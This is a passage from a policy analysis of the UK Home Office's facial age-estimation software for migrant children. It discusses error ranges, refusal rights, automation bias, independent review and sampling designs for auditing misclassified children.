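The open letter asks how people will be able to scrutinise and contest the results. To do that, they would need the photograph, the software version, the estimate and its range of error. *Home Office knew AI age checks for migrant children were flawed* reports that, in the leaked Home Office test, the software's estimates for people aged seventeen and a half fell between 14 and 22.5 in 19 cases out of 20. A boy with an estimated age of 22 could therefore point out that his result is within the software's usual range for people of seventeen and a half, though near the top. The range extends five years above the true age but only three and a half below it, which fits the software's tendency to overestimate teenagers' ages.

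A disclosure form would have to explain that this range describes the estimates given to people of one known age. The share of people with an estimate of 18 who are actually between 14 and 22.5 could differ from 95%, because it also depends on the mix of ages among the people scanned. The range came mainly from good photographs, so a webcam picture taken on the coast would need a wider one. Producing the form would cost little beyond translation.

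People might also want to refuse the scan. When advising on X-rays, the scientific committee recommended that asylum seekers be free to refuse, with no automatic assumption about their age if they did. EIN reported that the then home secretary, Suella Braverman, was expected to overrule this. The Home Office guide to the software does not mention refusal. A photograph is far less intrusive than an X-ray, but if officers treated refusal as a sign of adulthood, the software could weaken a person's claim to be a child without ever assessing them.

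Few 16-year-olds could use an error range a few hours after a sea crossing. An appropriate adult, an independent person who makes sure a young person understands what is happening, could explain the range and notice if the interpreter spoke the wrong dialect. A lawyer could ask for another photograph or challenge the decision. The inspector wanted guidance on when people can get independent advice before signing a statement that they are adults, and the department promised to add it by the end of 2025. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wants a free representative for every unaccompanied person who claims to be a child. That would require people on call at the ports day and night, and officials would sometimes have to wait for them before deciding. Telephone advice would be cheaper, but the lawyer would not see the client's face.

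The next assessor must also be free to disagree with the estimate. A rule saying so would not be enough, because automation bias affects even people who know they can overrule a computer. Social workers should therefore reach a provisional view before they see the estimate. The report that the Home Office now sends to councils would presumably include it, so the department could put the estimate in a separate document for social workers to open later. They could then still take account of a low estimate that officers had disregarded.

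Independence also depends on who employs the assessor. Baobab Centre's *New RMCC Briefing Raises Concerns About the National Age Assessment Board (NAAB)* describes age assessment as a safeguarding function that local authorities have traditionally carried out. The board is part of the Home Office, so if it reviewed a decision that someone is an adult, the department would be checking its own officers' use of its own software. The department has introduced quality checks on the board's interviews and discussed a separate board to oversee them. Council social workers avoid this conflict of interest, but they also make mistakes, and councils pay for the care of anyone they recognise as a child.

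### How to tell whether the software helps

In late 2025 an MP asked how the department would set its tolerance for the software's errors. Norris, the minister, replied on 1 December that testing would be "key in informing policy development", but gave no figure. In another answer to the UK Parliament that day, Norris said that protection against incorrect results would be a key part of the testing. POST lists how much accuracy is enough among the questions that Parliament still has to consider.

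Tests on stored photographs can measure only the software's errors. To see what happens to children, the Home Office would have to log the photograph, the software version, the estimate, each officer's view before and after seeing it, and the result of any later assessment. The most informative figure would be the number of people an officer was unsure about but classed as adults after seeing a high estimate, because without the software they would have gone to a council as children.

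The overturn rate alone could mislead. Suppose officers class 600 people as adults and 100 of them are children, an error rate of 17%. The software then makes officers confident enough to class another 200 people as adults, all correctly. The error rate falls to 12.5%, but the same 100 children are still in the wrong system. The department should therefore also publish the number of misclassified children per 1,000 people assessed.

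Both figures depend on finding the mistakes. By April, 936 of the people first assessed as adults in the second half of 2025 had no reassessment on record. Social workers could reassess a random 200 of them to estimate how many of the 936 were children. If five of the 200 were children, the best estimate for the whole group would be 23, with a plausible range of about 10 to 55. If 20 were, the estimate would be 94, with a range of about 60 to 140. Either result would remove much of the uncertainty in the official figures, and the reassessments would add about a tenth to the work councils already do in six months.

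### How many people to reassess

The right sample size depends on the purpose. If a share *r* of adult decisions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* people contains no children is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

With an error rate of 5%, this falls below 5% at 59 people. Finding no children among 59 would therefore be fairly good evidence that the rate is below 5%. To measure a rate to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, requires about:

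n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / m²

| Purpose | People to reassess |
|---|---|
| Find at least one child, with 95% probability, if 10% of adult decisions are wrong | 29 |
| The same, if 5% are wrong | 59 |
| The same, if 1% are wrong | 299 |
| Measure a rate of about 17% to within 5 percentage points | 217 |
| Measure it to within 3 percentage points | 603 |
| Detect a fall from 17% to 12%, with 80% probability | About 775 without the software and 775 with it |

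Results by group need larger samples. People from Sub-Saharan Africa made up 36% of age assessments in 2025. A sample of 217 with the same share would include 78 of them, giving a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for that group. The margin for girls from the region would be much wider. To measure the rate to within 5 points in each of three groups, the department would need to reassess about 650 people.

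Even a huge sample can't correct for mistakes by the second assessors. If they gave 5% of adults the benefit of the doubt, they would report ten children in a sample of 200 people who were all adults, and a target of 1% would be meaningless. The Home Office could estimate this effect by having two teams assess some people separately, and by following up anyone who later obtains a reliable document.

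A trial could show officers the estimate in a randomly chosen half of cases and withhold it in the rest, then reassess people from both halves. This would be more reliable than comparing the years before and after the launch, because the nationalities and ages of people arriving may change. Officers would decide the cases without an estimate just as they do now, so nobody would get a worse process than the current one.

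The department could also set stopping rules before it sees any results. Suppose a random sample taken without the software shows that 17% of adult decisions are wrong. The rule could be to suspend the software if 45 or more of the first 200 people reassessed while it is in use are children. If the true error rate were still 17%, this rule would suspend the software needlessly about 3% of the time. If the rate had risen to 25%, it would suspend the software about four times in five. A second rule could end the trial if, by a fixed date, the software had not reduced the number of misclassified children, so that ineffective software would not stay in use because nobody had shown it was harmful.

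The count should restart with each new version of the software, since two versions from one company can be inaccurate for different groups. These safeguards require money and staff time, but even without the software, random reassessment and automatic referral would find children whom officers misclassify today.

### Who gets to check

The Home Office announced the plan days after disbanding its scientific committee, and promised to "continue to consult closely with experts in the field". It has since said that the software requires different expertise from X-rays and scans. Cole replies that the software interprets biological changes in appearance, and that the committee specialised in biological growth and ageing. The department has a point about computer vision, but measuring the software's error around age 18 is a statistical problem. Cole, a medical statistician, offered to review the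 leaked test and says the department refused.

Another former member, the forensic geneticist Denise Syndercombe-Court, does not object to the software in principle, but wants scientists and statisticians to examine it before it is used. She told The Independent that she had seen no evidence that it would be fair and proportionate to the people it would be used on.

The Home Office points to the independent review it has commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, which has relevant experience. The Home Office's *Facial recognition technology tests* makes public the laboratory's earlier evaluations of face recognition algorithms, including one from Cognitec. In December 2025 the laboratory also published a report on the algorithm used for facial recognition searches of the Police National Database, and 11 days later a minister told Parliament that the government had already acted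 on the findings, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025). The age estimation review would be most useful if the Home Office published it before the launch. Reviewing the department's reports is narrower than running new tests of the software, and neither would show how officers at Dover respond to an estimate when they are busy.

The Home Office set a precedent for studying the people as well when it commissioned the National Centre for Social Research to evaluate the National Age Assessment Board. The evaluation ran in two stages between October 2023 and December 2024, and the Home Office published the results. Researchers examined whether the board was working as intended and whether people thought it was meeting its aims. A study of the software would also have to check whether the age decisions were right.

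Independent testers would need suitable photographs too. The government's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* discussed a validation dataset that would represent the wider population, and estimated that a fuller version with training data would cost millions of pounds. It concluded that consent was the only viable legal basis for collecting the photographs. Even that dataset would not represent exhausted teenagers from Sudan and Eritrea, so it could supplement a trial at the border but not replace one.

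In the dispute over the leaked test report, the Home Office's "safe space" argument for refusing the journalists' request is reasonable for unfinished policy advice but weaker for measurements that ministers have used in public. The July answer to Parliament cited what appear to be the same tests, on about 2.5 million images, as showing "promising performance and accuracy". The department told The Independent that the report's conclusions did not relate to buying from any particular company. But in response to another information request, it confirmed that it had tested software from seven suppliers, including Cognitec, the supplier it chose. It therefore has results for Cognitec's software on its own photographs, and the public would learn more from those results than from the American data.

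The open letter asked for the department's equality and data protection impact assessments within 21 days. The July answer said that differences between groups and the equality duty had been "a crucial part" of testing and policy work, but did not include the assessments. In late October, Foxglove was still asking supporters to email the home secretary to demand their release. The department could remove details that would help people cheat the software and publish the rest, including the error rates for each group and its reasons for considering them acceptable.
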